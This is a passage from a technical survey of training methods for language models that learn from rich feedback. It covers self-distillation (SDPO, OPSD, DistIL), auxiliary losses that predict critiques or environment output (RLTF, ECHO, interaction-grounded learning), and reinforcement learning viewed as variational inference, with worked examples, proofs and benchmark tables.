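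Giving the teacher the answer also makes it assign low probability to words such as "wait" and "maybe", because it doesn't need the checks that a model without the answer begins with those words. Robert and Qader report that distillation lowered the accuracy of some models trained for long reasoning by up to 17% in relative terms, while it helped models trained to answer directly. Hübotter and colleagues present SDPO's short answers as more efficient reasoning, and one of GRPO's answers to a chemistry question does contain "Wait" 25 times and go in circles. But they ran Qwen3-8B with its long-reasoning mode switched off, so their experiments don't show how SDPO would affect a model that relies on such checks.

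Unlike revision, re-scoring also requires the teacher to predict what comes next in the student's text, even if a wrong approach in the first few lines may have put the answer beyond repair. *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) warns that the teacher's signal may become unreliable in such cases, and adds training on the correct solution.

### A better teacher can make the student worse

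All these methods assume that a student improves as it moves towards a better teacher. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, prove that this assumption can fail with the reverse KL that SDPO used for coding.

An example with three possible answers shows this. The good answer has a reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.5 and the bad one 0. The table shows the probability of each answer for the student, the teacher, and the student after a small step with each of two losses.

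| | Good | Mediocre | Bad | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Student after a reverse-KL step | 0.029 | 0.729 | 0.242 | 0.394 |
| Student after a cross-entropy step | 0.068 | 0.712 | 0.220 | 0.424 |

The steps use the *natural gradient*, an idealised update that measures distance by how much the probabilities change instead of how much the parameters change. For a small step of size η, reverse KL turns the student's probability π(v) for answer v into

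π(v) · [ 1 + η · ( log( π_T(v) / π(v) ) + KL(π ‖ π_T) ) ]

where π_T is the teacher. The KL divergence here is about 1.40. For the good answer, the logarithm is log(0.50/0.02), or 3.22, so with η = 0.1 its probability grows by 46%. But 46% of 0.02 is only 0.009. The bad answer grows by 21%, which is 0.042 because it starts at 0.20. The mediocre answer loses 0.051 in total, and most of that goes to the bad answer. Expected reward falls from 0.41 to 0.394, although the teacher is better than the student.

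In general, a small reverse-KL step raises the expected reward only if the answers the student overweights relative to the teacher tend to be poor. Here the student most overweights the mediocre answer, which earns more than the student's average reward.

The alternative loss is the *forward cross-entropy*:

H(π_T, π) = −Σ_v π_T(v) · log π(v)

For a small step, its natural gradient changes the student's probability to

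π(v) + η · ( π_T(v) − π(v) )

This is a mixture of student and teacher, so the expected reward rises by η times the difference between the teacher's expected reward and the student's. That difference is 0.14, so a step of η = 0.1 raises the expected reward by 0.014, to 0.424.

If the teacher never changed, repeated reverse-KL steps would still bring the student to match it, because the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal. In this example, the expected reward would fall to about 0.36 after five steps, return to 0.41 after about twelve, and then climb towards 0.55. In practice, the teacher does change, because each new answer brings new feedback and SDPO's teacher slowly follows the student. The student may never take the later steps that make up for the early loss, and if it gets worse, it can make its teacher worse too.

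This objection doesn't apply to OPSD with forward KL. When the teacher is fixed, forward KL and forward cross-entropy differ only by the teacher's entropy, which is constant, so they give the same gradient at each token. In their theory, Agrawal and colleagues group OPSD with methods that use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to KL, for which they also can't guarantee improvement. But their mathematics experiments run OPSD with forward KL.

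### When an early token causes a later problem

Agrawal and colleagues' other objection applies to both SDPO and OPSD. Suppose the student writes a program with an unsuitable data structure on line 5, and the teacher's predictions differ from the student's only on line 40, where the data structure causes trouble. SDPO corrects line 40 but not line 5, because its gradient treats the text before each token as fixed and leaves out the effect of earlier choices on that text. The teacher's predictions would often differ on line 5 too, since the feedback is in its prompt from the start, but nothing guarantees this.

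The paper proves the point with a problem that has two steps and three actions, a, b and c. At the first step, teacher and student both choose each action a third of the time. If the first action is a, they disagree at the second step, and the form of the student's policy prevents it from ever matching the teacher there. The only reward is 1 for choosing b first. A gradient computed separately for each step leaves the first choice unchanged, because teacher and student already agree on it, and the expected reward stays at 1/3. The full gradient also includes the effect of the first choice on later disagreement, so it lowers the probability of a to 1/5. This raises the probability of b, and therefore the expected reward, to 2/5.

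The proof shows that the simpler gradient can miss something useful, but not that the full one is always better. If choosing a were rewarded, the full gradient would lower the reward from 1/3 to 1/5. Avoiding places where the student and teacher disagree helps only if those places are also bad for the reward.

### DistIL

Agrawal and colleagues' own method, DistIL (from "distributional imitation learning"), addresses both objections. It builds on DAgger, a 2011 algorithm in which a learner acts by itself and an expert shows what it would have done in each situation the learner reached. DistIL's expert gives a probability for every next token instead of one action. The loss is

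L(θ) = E[ Σ_t H( π_T(· | s_t), π_θ(· | s_t) ) ]

where s_t is the question and the answer up to token t, and the average E is over answers written by the student. If H_t is the cross-entropy at position t and y_t is the token written there, the full gradient is

E[ Σ_t ∇H_t ] + E[ Σ_t ∇log π_θ(y_t | s_t) · (H_(t+1) + H_(t+2) + …) ]

The first part moves the student towards the teacher at each token. The second makes a token less likely if the cross-entropy at later tokens tends to be high. In practice, the researchers replace the sum in brackets with an average over the remaining tokens, because the sum became too large on long answers.

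The second part also makes DistIL discourage tokens that lead to open-ended passages, which the paper doesn't discuss. Cross-entropy is the KL divergence plus the teacher's own entropy, so it is high wherever the teacher spreads its probability over many tokens, even if the student's distribution is identical. This effect could be a disadvantage on tasks that need exploration.

Estimating the loss requires only samples from the teacher, so the teacher could be a person or a commercial model that returns only text. SDPO, by contrast, needs the teacher's probabilities.

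The paper proves three results about DistIL. The first is the improvement in the three-answer example. For a small enough natural-gradient step,

J(new student) = J(student) + η · Δ + O(η²)

where J is expected reward, Δ is the teacher's lead, and O(η²) stands for terms that become negligible for small steps. This assumes that the situations the student reaches stay the same during the step, and that some small change of its parameters moves its probabilities straight towards the teacher's. A table with a separate entry for every situation meets the second condition exactly, but a neural network may not.

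The second result bounds how far the student remains behind a fixed teacher after n rounds. Up to a constant factor, the gap in expected reward is at most

√( σ² · H · C / 2 ) · (2C₀ / n)^(1/4) + (μ · H · C / 2) · √( 2C₀ / n )

Here H is the number of tokens in an answer. C is the largest ratio between the teacher's and the student's probability for any token during training, and C₀ is the largest KL divergence between them at the start. σ² measures how much the outcome varies with the teacher's random choices, and μ is the most that one wrong token can worsen the outcome if the teacher takes over afterwards. The gap shrinks to zero as n grows, but the bound is far too loose to predict real training times. With answers of 1,000 tokens, C = 25 as in the three-answer example, C₀ = μ = 1 and a teacher that makes no random choices, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only after about 31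 billion rounds.

The third result concerns the chance of finding at least one correct answer in several attempts. For a question x with right-or-wrong answers, let p_T be the teacher's probability of a correct answer and p_θ the student's. Then

−H( π_T(· | x), π_θ(· | x) ) ≤ p_T · log p_θ

The student can't give any one correct answer a higher probability than all correct answers together, so lowering the cross-entropy raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the student's success rate. On this scale, going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%, so the loss favours progress on questions the student rarely solves. The bound is weak for long answers, though, because the probability of any exact wording is tiny.

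### Results for DistIL

The table shows average accuracy on four science subjects after five hours of training, the share of LiveCodeBench problems solved, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Science, Qwen3-8B | Science, Olmo3-7B | LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-8B | Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | Mathematics, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 28.4% | – | 55.8% | 66.4% |
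| GRPO | 71.1% | 62.7% | 40.5% | 55.8% | 66.4% |
| SDPO | 73.0% | 68.8% | 46.7% | 56.1% | 67.3% |
| OPSD | – | – | – | 57.1% | 67.4% |
| DistIL | 76.1% | 71.9% | 48.2% | 58.5% | 68.0% |

DistIL has the best average in every column, but its leads over other self-distillation methods are much smaller than SDPO's lead over GRPO on code. On LiveCodeBench, 1.5 points is about two problems.

On Qwen3-8B, DistIL's largest gain over SDPO is in physics, where DistIL scored 80.8% and SDPO 72.4%. Most of this gap may come from SDPO's settings. Agrawal and colleagues used one configuration for all science subjects, but SDPO reached 80.6% in physics when Hübotter and colleagues chose its settings separately for each subject. DistIL might also improve with such tuning.

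The mathematics experiment used 738 training problems that Qwen3-4B had failed to solve in 512 attempts, with reference solutions in the teacher's prompt. Training with GRPO brought no improvement, as expected. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference solutions made both models worse, lowering their averages to 52.4% and 65.2%.

These experiments also allow a rough test of the two objections. SDPO and OPSD differed here only in the direction of the KL divergence, and forward KL did better by 1.0 point on the smaller model and 0.1 on the larger one. Reverse KL didn't make either model worse on average, so the failure in the three-answer example doesn't seem to dominate in practice. DistIL beat OPSD by 1.4 and 0.6 points. Since both methods pull the student towards the teacher in the same way at each token, much of this gain probably comes from the credit for early tokens.

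Other evidence on that credit is mixed. In materials science, DistIL did worse and was less stable without it, but GRPO beat the full method in that subject on Qwen3-8B, by 77.1% to 76.2%. Hübotter and colleagues had tried a similar full gradient with SDPO's reverse KL and found no measurable gain.

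## Learning better internal representations by predicting the feedback

A model can use a message such as "division by zero, line 73" to correct its program, but it can also learn by trying to predict the message. Given the contest problem and its own program, it learns to assign a high probability to the error output that the tests return. It can do this well only if it can tell from the program that a denominator may become zero. A model that can tell this may also write fewer programs with this fault.

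A language model converts the text so far into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and only its last layer converts these into probabilities for the next token. The intermediate numbers are the model's *representation* of the text. A *feature* is a property that is easy to read off from them, such as "this variable may be zero". The model uses the same layers to predict the tokens of programs and of error messages, so a feature it learns for predicting messages is also available when it writes programs.

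The training loss is the ordinary one for language models, applied to the feedback:

L(θ) = −Σ_t log p_θ( f_t | x, y, f_<t )

Here x is the question, y is the attempt and f_t is token t of the feedback. Free-energy methods minimise an upper bound on the same quantity. The loss contains no reward, so eight failed programs with eight different error messages provide eight training examples, while GRPO gets no training signal from them. But the loss doesn't make the model use the features it learns from predicting feedback when it writes a program, so researchers usually add the loss to reinforcement learning as an *auxiliary task* and check whether the model's answers improve.

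### Learning from a critique in two turns

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, by Song, Chen and colleagues, tests this idea alongside a form of self-distillation. In their setting, RLTF, critiques are available during training but not in use, so only the model's first answer counts in the end. Training proceeds in two turns:

1. The model answers a question, and a critic writes a critique of up to 200 words.
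2. If the answer was wrong, the model writes a second one with the first answer and the critique in view.

Each answer gets a reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both turns could teach the model only to follow critiques, which wouldn't help it without a critic. Song and colleagues therefore add one of two losses.

Their self-distillation trains the model to give the second answer in response to the question alone. Unlike SDPO, which re-scores the original answer token by token, it learns from a new answer and weights it by its reward:

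A_i = r(second answer i) − mean reward of the first answers

Suppose two of eight first answers are right, and the critiques then lead to six second answers, all correct. Subtracting the first answers' average reward, 0.25, gives each second answer an advantage of 0.75, so the model keeps learning from good revisions until its first answers are good too. Subtracting the second answers' own average, 1, would give each an advantage of zero.

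The model wrote these revisions with the critique in its prompt. An exact method would correct for this by multiplying each update by the answer's probability without the critique divided by its probability with the critique. On problems from AIME 2024, these two probabilities differed by an average of 142 nats for a whole answer, a factor of about 10^62. Song and colleagues dropped the correction and accepted some bias, which gave more stable training and better results than limiting the ratio.

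The other method, *feedback modelling*, adds the critique-prediction loss with a weight of 0.2. Under a separate prompt, the model acts as the critic of its own answer, and the loss is low if it gives a high probability to what the real critic wrote. The update treats the answer as fixed, so it doesn't directly encourage answers that are easy to criticise. After training, the model can also critique and revise its own answers. On logic puzzles and mathematics, this helped for a few rounds before the gains levelled off.

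### Directions that rare successes barely move

Why might predicting critiques help a model that rarely succeeds? Song and colleagues analyse a simplified policy whose probabilities depend on learned features, and assume that all training answers come from the initial model. Let w be the parameters that determine the features, and let s(x, y) be the gradient of log π_w(y | x), the direction in parameter space that most increases the probability of answer y. With a pass-or-fail reward, the expected update is

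g = ε · E[ s(x, y) | success ]

where ε is the initial success rate. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, leaves the direction of this expected update unchanged, because s averages to zero over all the model's answers to a question.

If the success rate ε is small, random variation hides the update. The paper proves that determining even the sign of one component of g takes on the order of 1/ε attempts, or about 100 when ε is 1%.

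More data solves that problem, but another would remain even with unlimited data. Some directions in parameter space hardly affect the probability of any answer that currently succeeds, so rewarding those answers hardly moves the parameters along them. If a model solves only logic puzzles without the phrase "if and only if", for example, its features for handling that phrase may get almost no signal from the reward. The paper measures this with the matrix

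Σ = E[ s sᵀ | success ]

For a unit vector u, uᵀΣu is the average squared size of s along u among successful answers. The *low-signal subspace* is spanned by the eigenvectors of Σ for which this average is below a small threshold η. The part of the initial update within this subspace has length at most ε√η, which is 0.001 when ε and η are both 0.01.

Critiques also describe failed answers, so predicting them can move the parameters in directions that successes don't reveal. If Π keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the low-signal subspace, then after T steps of critique prediction

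E‖Π(w_T − w_0)‖² = ρ²λ² · ( T · tr(ΠCΠ) + T² · ‖Πm‖² )

where ρ is the step size, λ is the weight of the loss, m is the average critique-prediction gradient and C is its covariance. This formula holds if every gradient is computed at the initial parameters. The T² term describes steady movement in one direction, and the T term describes random wandering caused by sampling.

The result is weaker than it may seem because the paper assumes most of what one would want to prove, namely that m has a component in the low-signal subspace and that C covers every direction there. Pure noise would also produce the T term, and the corresponding bound for reward-only training omits sampling noise, so only the T² term makes a fair comparison. The theorem would apply equally to critiques of an answer's layout if their gradients met the same assumptions. The main limit, which Song and colleagues acknowledge,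 is that they "do not prove reward improvement here."

### Results on puzzles, mathematics and writing

The learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the critic was Qwen3-235B, a model about 29 times as large. The table gives the quality of first answers, without any critique. The names in brackets are training sets.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one turn | GRPO, two turns | Self-distillation | Feedback modelling |
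|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (distances in a grid) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (DAPO) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (DeepMath) | 37.6% | 55.8% | 57.8% | 59.8% | 63.6% |
| AIME 2024 (DAPO) | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |
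| AIME 2024 (DeepMath) | 2.5% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| LitBench (stories, out of 10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench (out of 10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Both methods beat both versions of GRPO on every test, and by more than 40 points on two of the puzzles. The gains in mathematics are much smaller, and language models judged the creative writing. On Shortest Path, one-turn GRPO ended up answering "infeasible" to every puzzle, so its 38.5% score is presumably the share of test grids that have no path. Two-turn GRPO reached 95.0% on Binary Matrix without either extra loss, which is an exception to the paper's claim that training on both turns does little to improve the first answer.

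This is good evidence of better behaviour, but it doesn't show that better features caused it. The critic was told to give concrete hints, and some critiques contained the solution. One listed every square on the correct path, and another corrected a sum in a competition problem to 56,841, which was the answer. Predicting such a critique partly means predicting the solution, so the small model may have improved by learning solutions from a much larger one. The experiments include no comparison with training on the critic's own solutions. When Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a statement that the answer was correct or incorrect, self-distillation did worse. The content of the critiques therefore mattered, but this result doesn't show whether the useful part was the diagnosis or the solution.

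### Decoding a reward that the learner never sees

The RLTF learner could already read English and also received rewards. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner that must learn to interpret its feedback without receiving rewards. For instance, a prosthetic arm might receive signals from its user's brain after each movement without being told which signals mean approval.

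At each step, the learner sees a context x, takes one of K actions and receives a feedback vector y. The action either succeeds or fails, but the learner never finds out which. It has to learn a policy π together with a decoder ψ, a function that turns y into an estimated reward between 0 and 1. Choosing both to maximise the average decoded reward fails, because a decoder that always returns 1 is then optimal. Xie and colleagues instead maximise the policy's lead over random actions:

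V(π, ψ) − V(π_random, ψ) = ( V(π) − V(π_random) ) · Δψ

V(π, ψ) is the average decoded reward and V(π) is the true success rate. Δψ is the difference between the decoder's average output after successes and after failures. The learner can estimate the left side without rewards. If Δψ is positive, a policy with a higher value on the left also has a higher true success rate.

The equation requires the feedback to depend only on success or failure, not on the context or the action. The feedback must also contain some information about success, since otherwise Δψ is zero for every decoder. Even then, the learner could end up with a policy that always fails and a decoder that mistakes failure for success. Xie and colleagues rule this out by assuming that random actions usually fail. With ten actions, one of them correct, a perfect policy and decoder score (1 − 0.1) · 1 = 0.9, while the reversed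 pair scores (0 − 0.1) · (−1) = 0.1. With two actions, both pairs score 0.5 and the learner can't tell them apart.

In the experiment, the learner saw an image of a handwritten digit and guessed which digit it was. The feedback was another handwritten digit, a one if the guess was correct and a zero if it was wrong, but the learner was not told what these images meant. From 60,000 random guesses, it learned to recognise 82.2% of digits. A learner given the true reward for each guess reached 85.6%, and one given the correct labels reached 90.6%. The success rate is measured against the true labels, so this is clear evidence of better behaviour, although on a very simple task.

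Xie and colleagues also prove that studying the feedback alone can't always replace interaction-grounded learning. Suppose a correct guess produces an image of a seven, and a wrong guess produces an image of any of the other nine digits at random. Random guesses are right 10% of the time, so all ten digits appear equally often in the feedback, as they would if three signaled success instead of seven. A program that sorts the feedback images into groups therefore can't tell which digit signals success, but interaction-grounded learning can, because it relates the feedback to contexts and actions.

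The requirement that feedback depend only on success suits a user's habitual sign of approval, but not a critique such as "Division by zero, line 73", which also depends on the program. *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-inclusive Feedback* (2022) extends the method to feedback that also depends on the action. It shows that some assumption of this kind is necessary, because without one the problem can be impossible to solve even when the context, action and feedback together determine the reward. Language models avoid much of this difficulty because they have already learned in pretraining what "error" usually means.

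### Predicting what the environment returns

An agent that books flights on a website sees a new page after every click, and a coding agent sees the terminal's output after every command. Standard training puts these observations in the model's context but doesn't train the model to predict them. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does train the model to predict them, and uses no reward. At each step of an expert demonstration, the untrained agent proposes several other actions, and the researchers carry them out and record what happens, such as an error message after an invalid date. The model first learns to predict these outcomes from the situation and the action, then learns to imitate the expert.

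Across eight environments and three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, this method always beat imitation alone, by 5.0 points on average. The largest gain was on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where the smallest model's success rate rose from 41.8% to 60.2%. The smallest gain was 0.9 points, on question answering with a search engine. On unfamiliar versions of the household tasks in ALFWorld, an 8-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 63.3% to 78.1%, a much larger gain than on familiar ones. Agents trained this way also still did better after further training with GRPO in all three environments tested.

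The method still needs expert demonstrations, although on WebShop an eighth of them was enough to beat imitation of the full set. A variant called self-reflection can work better than predicting outcomes. The model compares the outcomes of the expert's action and its own, explains why the expert's action was better, and trains on that explanation. On travel planning, where agents must satisfy many constraints at once, self-reflection gained between 12.8 and 15.0 points, compared with between 5.5 and 8.9 for outcome prediction.

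Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, add the prediction loss to reinforcement learning itself. Their agents work in a terminal and train on

L = L_GRPO + λ · L_env

where L_env is the cross-entropy on the terminal's output and λ is 0.05. GRPO already runs the model over the whole transcript, so the extra loss costs almost nothing.

| | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, ECHO | Qwen3-14B, GRPO | Qwen3-14B, ECHO |
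|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 held-out tasks | 54.9% | 63.7% | 60.3% | 65.0% |
| TerminalBench-2.0 | 2.70% | 5.17% | 5.17% | 10.79% |

TerminalBench-2.0 has 89 tasks with five attempts at each, so Qwen3-8B's doubled score reflects an increase from 12 successful attempts to 23. The results on the held-out tasks are more convincing for this model. Another 8-billion-parameter model, first trained on about 15,000 expert demonstrations, gained 9.6 points on the held-out tasks but only 0.2 on TerminalBench-2.0.

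Shrivastava and colleagues also measured prediction separately, on transcripts from a larger model. On the held-out tasks, ECHO cut Qwen3-8B's loss on the terminal's output from 0.29 to 0.07 nats per token, which shows that ECHO's agents learned how terminals respond. GRPO barely changed this loss but raised the success rate on the same tasks from 34.2% to 54.9%, so an agent can get much better at the tasks without getting better at predicting the terminal's output.

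*Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) applies the same idea before reinforcement learning, by training on the terminal outputs in expert transcripts as well as the expert's commands. *EnvRL* (2026) adds the reverse task during reinforcement learning, in which the model infers an action from the observations just before and after it. Details that no action affects help little with this task, so the task may steer the model's features towards things the agent can control.

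### Representations for rewards that come later

If prediction doesn't need a reward, an agent could learn about its environment before anyone decides what it should do there. The value of an action is the sum of the rewards it leads to, and this depends on how often the agent will visit each situation and on the reward in each. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, learn about the visits first and add the reward later. They train two networks, F and B, so that

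F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′)

approximates how often the agent will reach situation s′ and take action a′ there, if it starts with action a in situation s and then follows policy z. Visits in the near future count more, and the number is relative to how common s′ and a′ are in the training data. When a reward r arrives, the agent computes

z_r = E[ r(s, a) · B(s, a) ]

over situations and actions from the training data, and in each situation takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z_r) · z_r. If F and B are exact, this policy is optimal for any reward, with no further training.

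A network may need to be enormous to be exact, and smaller ones lose information. The vector z_r has a fixed length (about 100 numbers were enough for navigation), and the method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. If B records an agent's position in a maze but not the colour of the floor, the agent can't learn to prefer red squares, even when the reward clearly favours them.

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same representation when people only say which of two stretches of behaviour they prefer. The method searches for a z that points towards the average B of the preferred stretches and away from the average B of the others. It needs far fewer labels than training a separate reward model, and it beat earlier methods on simulated walking, navigation and robotic manipulation. Searching for z with F and B fixed often wasn't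 enough, because pretraining hadn't prepared the networks for the specific task, so the full method also adjusts F and B to fit the preferences.

A related approach predicts a representation of the future instead of the observations. Ni, Ni and colleagues (2026) argue in *DT-JEPA* that reconstructing observations can force a model to learn details that don't matter for decisions. Their model predicts a summary of the next stretch of behaviour from the previous one, then uses the prediction to choose actions. It learns from recordings without rewards and adapts to a new reward with limited practice. On D4RL, a standard collection of simulated control tasks, it outperformed earlier methods of the same family.

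Predicting summaries has its own risk, because a network could make the task trivial by giving every future the same summary. Ni and colleagues prove that the information the representation carries about the future is at least

E[ log q(F_t | H_t) ] + H(F_t)

where H_t is the representation of the past, F_t is the summary of the future, q is the prediction and H(F_t) is the entropy of the summaries. Their loss includes only the first term, which would keep improving if all the summaries became identical. To discourage this, the network that writes the summaries is a slow-moving average of the one in training, much like SDPO's teacher.

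### Predictable but useless

Cross-entropy on a log counts every token equally, whether or not it matters for the task. Suppose a command prints a directory listing of 199 tokens, followed by one token that shows whether the tests passed. Lowering the loss on the listing from 0.5 to 0.1 nats per token reduces the total loss by about 80 nats. Raising the probability of the right test result from 50% to 90% reduces it by only 0.6. Learning the listing therefore lowers the loss more than 130 times as much, even though the agent needs the test result. Critiques should suffer less from this problem, because a good critic has already picked out what matters.

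Shrivastava and colleagues ran into several forms of this problem. They left the terminal's standard warning messages out of the loss, because the model memorised them within about 60 training steps and then had nothing more to learn from them. When they set the weight of the loss to λ = 0.1, the agents stopped improving or got worse, and at λ = 0.2 some runs collapsed into behaviour whose output was easy to predict but no longer useful.

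They also took a trained ECHO agent, switched off the reward and continued training with only the prediction loss. Success rose by 10.0 points on tasks that involved writing Python scripts and by 5.2 on a mixed set of terminal tasks, but fell by 3.9 on a third set, OpenThoughts-TBLite. These figures use the best result during training, so even the best result on the third set was below the starting score. Shrivastava and colleagues suspect the results differ because a Python error often shows what to change next, whereas the third set depends more on files and settings that the terminal doesn't display. On the two sets that improved, they had also removed attempts with malformed commands, since otherwise the model could learn to predict its own failures.

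*When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) tests whether an agent benefits from predicting an observation or just from seeing it, using small networks that must keep track of a hidden state to earn rewards. On one task where reward alone often failed, the researchers added an observation that occasionally revealed something about the state. Agents that only saw it earned an average reward of 0.90, and agents that also had to predict it earned 0.93, so most of the benefit on familiar inputs came from seeing it. A score for how well a simple classifier could read the hidden state from the network's features rose from 0.38 to 0.47 with prediction. Prediction made a larger difference to reward on unfamiliar inputs, where the average rose from 0.61 to 0.80, though with only five runs and much variation between them. On easy tasks, even training the network to predict the true hidden state added almost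 nothing, because the network had already learned the state from the reward.

Newer methods try to choose which observations to predict. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) selects observations based on how uncertain the agent was about its action, and adjusts the weight of the prediction loss based on the rewards the agent is earning. *Model What Matters* (2026) likewise trains only on observations it selects as relevant to the agent's decisions. Selecting observations requires some signal of what matters, and in both methods the agent still learns from rewards.

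## Learning from feedback as approximate inference

The same failure can have several causes, so a learner that reads a log still has to work out which is likely. A programmer starts with a rough idea of which faults are common and revises it after reading the log. Bayes' rule gives the ideal revision, but computing it exactly is often impractical. *Variational inference* looks for a good approximation instead, by minimising a quantity called *variational free energy*.

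The same mathematics describes reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In May 2026, researchers used it to design a method that, unlike SDPO, trains the self-teacher to read feedback.

### Beliefs about why a program failed

Let o be an observation, such as a line in a log, and let z be its hidden cause. The learner has a model p(o, z), which multiplies the prior probability of each cause by the probability of the observation under that cause. It also has a belief q(z), which gives each cause a probability. Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, defines the variational free energy of this belief as

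F(q) = E_q[ log q(z) − log p(o, z) ]

where E_q is the average over causes drawn from q. The probability p(o, z) equals p(z | o) · p(o), where p(z | o) is the posterior, the belief that Bayes' rule would give. Substituting this into the definition gives

F(q) = KL( q(z) ‖ p(z | o) ) − log p(o)

The last term, −log p(o), is the *surprise*. It is large when the observation has low probability under the model. Because the surprise doesn't depend on q, adjusting q to lower the free energy brings the belief closer to the posterior. The free energy can never fall below the surprise.

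Suppose a program fails because of either an off-by-one error, with a prior probability of 0.7, or a division by zero, with a prior probability of 0.3. The log contains a line that appears in 2% of off-by-one failures and 90% of division-by-zero failures. The joint probabilities are 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, which add up to 0.284. Dividing each by this sum gives a posterior of about 0.05 for the off-by-one error and 0.95 for the division by zero. The surprise of seeing the line is −log 0.284, or 1.26 nats.

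| Belief (off-by-one, division by zero) | KL from belief to posterior | Surprise | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of off-by-one (1, 0) | 3.01 | 1.26 | 4.27 |
| The prior (0.7, 0.3) | 1.51 | 1.26 | 2.77 |
| Certain of division by zero (0, 1) | 0.05 | 1.26 | 1.31 |
| The posterior (0.05, 0.95) | 0 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

A learner that ignores the log and keeps its prior has a free energy of 2.77. A learner that must put all its probability on one cause should choose the division by zero, which gives a free energy almost as low as the posterior's.

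With two causes, a learner can compute the posterior directly. But if each of 40 lines may or may not be faulty, there are over a trillion combinations, and Bayes' rule requires a sum over all of them. F avoids that sum because its definition requires only the joint probability of causes drawn from q. A learner can therefore estimate F from samples and search for the best belief of some simple form.

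A learner can also lower the free energy by changing its model so that what it observed becomes less surprising. If it used the posterior above as its new prior, the same log line would have a surprise of only 0.15 nats next time, though a sensible learner would average over many failures first. The *expectation–maximisation* (EM) algorithm alternates between improving the belief in the E-step and improving the model in the M-step. As *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) explains, both steps lower the same free energy. ECHO's loss on terminal output is also a surprise, but ECHO needs no separate belief because a language model computes the output's probability directly.

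Machine-learning papers often reverse the sign and maximise −F, the *evidence lower bound* (ELBO).

### Reinforcement learning as inference

To carry this over to training, we can replace the hidden cause with an answer y, the prior with the reference model π_ref, and the log line with the statement that the answer is good. Writing the joint probability as prior times likelihood gives a third form of the free energy:

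F(q) = KL( q(z) ‖ p(z) ) − E_q[ log p(o | z) ]

If we define the probability that answer y is good as exp(r(x, y)/β), the free energy of a policy π is

F(π) = KL( π ‖ π_ref ) − E[ r(x, y) ] / β = −J(π) / β

where J is the KL-regularised objective. Maximising J is therefore the same as minimising free energy, and the optimal policy, the reference model reweighted by exp(r/β), is the posterior over good answers. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for an agent's complete runs.

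This reading requires rewards of zero or less, because a probability can't exceed 1. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward can ensure this without changing the posterior. For example, if correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, subtracting 1 makes the rewards 0 and −1. With β = 0.5, correct answers then count as good with probability 1 and wrong ones with probability exp(−2), or about 0.14.

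Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that RL with a KL penalty succeeds because it minimises a divergence from a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. Without the penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if the reward is perfect. Methods that minimise a different divergence from the same target work about as well, although they are not reinforcement learning.

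Later practice fits this conclusion poorly. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda et al., 2026) drops the KL penalty from GRPO because recent work found that it can hurt performance, and Critique-GRPO drops it too. Training may stop long before these policies collapse, and a checker that accepts many different answers makes collapse less likely.

Korbak and colleagues point out that choosing the target distribution and approximating it are separate problems, so a bad result may come from a reward that doesn't capture what people want or from an algorithm that fails to reach the target. Developers can also approximate the target without training, for example by sampling answers from the reference model and discarding unacceptable ones. But they acknowledge that their view gives little guidance on settings such as β. It also doesn't explain why reward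 in RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model.

The idea that reinforcement learning is a kind of inference predates its use with language models. Sergey Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, shows that one form of reinforcement learning is exact inference when actions have predictable results and variational inference when they don't. Results are predictable for a model writing an answer, because each token just extends the text, but not for an agent using a website. If the agent reasoned only from the assumption that it will succeed, it would also infer that the website will respond favourably, which it can't control.

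A more serious objection concerns exploration. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows that the popular version of this approach can do badly on very basic problems because it ignores what the learner could learn from an action. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) attributes this to treating exponentiated rewards as probabilities and calls the resulting posteriors "invalid and arbitrarily poor". The formula treats the reward of every answer as known. But after a model has failed a contest problem 64 times, the rewards of untried programs are still unknown, and describing the optimum as a posterior doesn't help the model find a program that passes.

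### A critique makes the posterior easier to approximate

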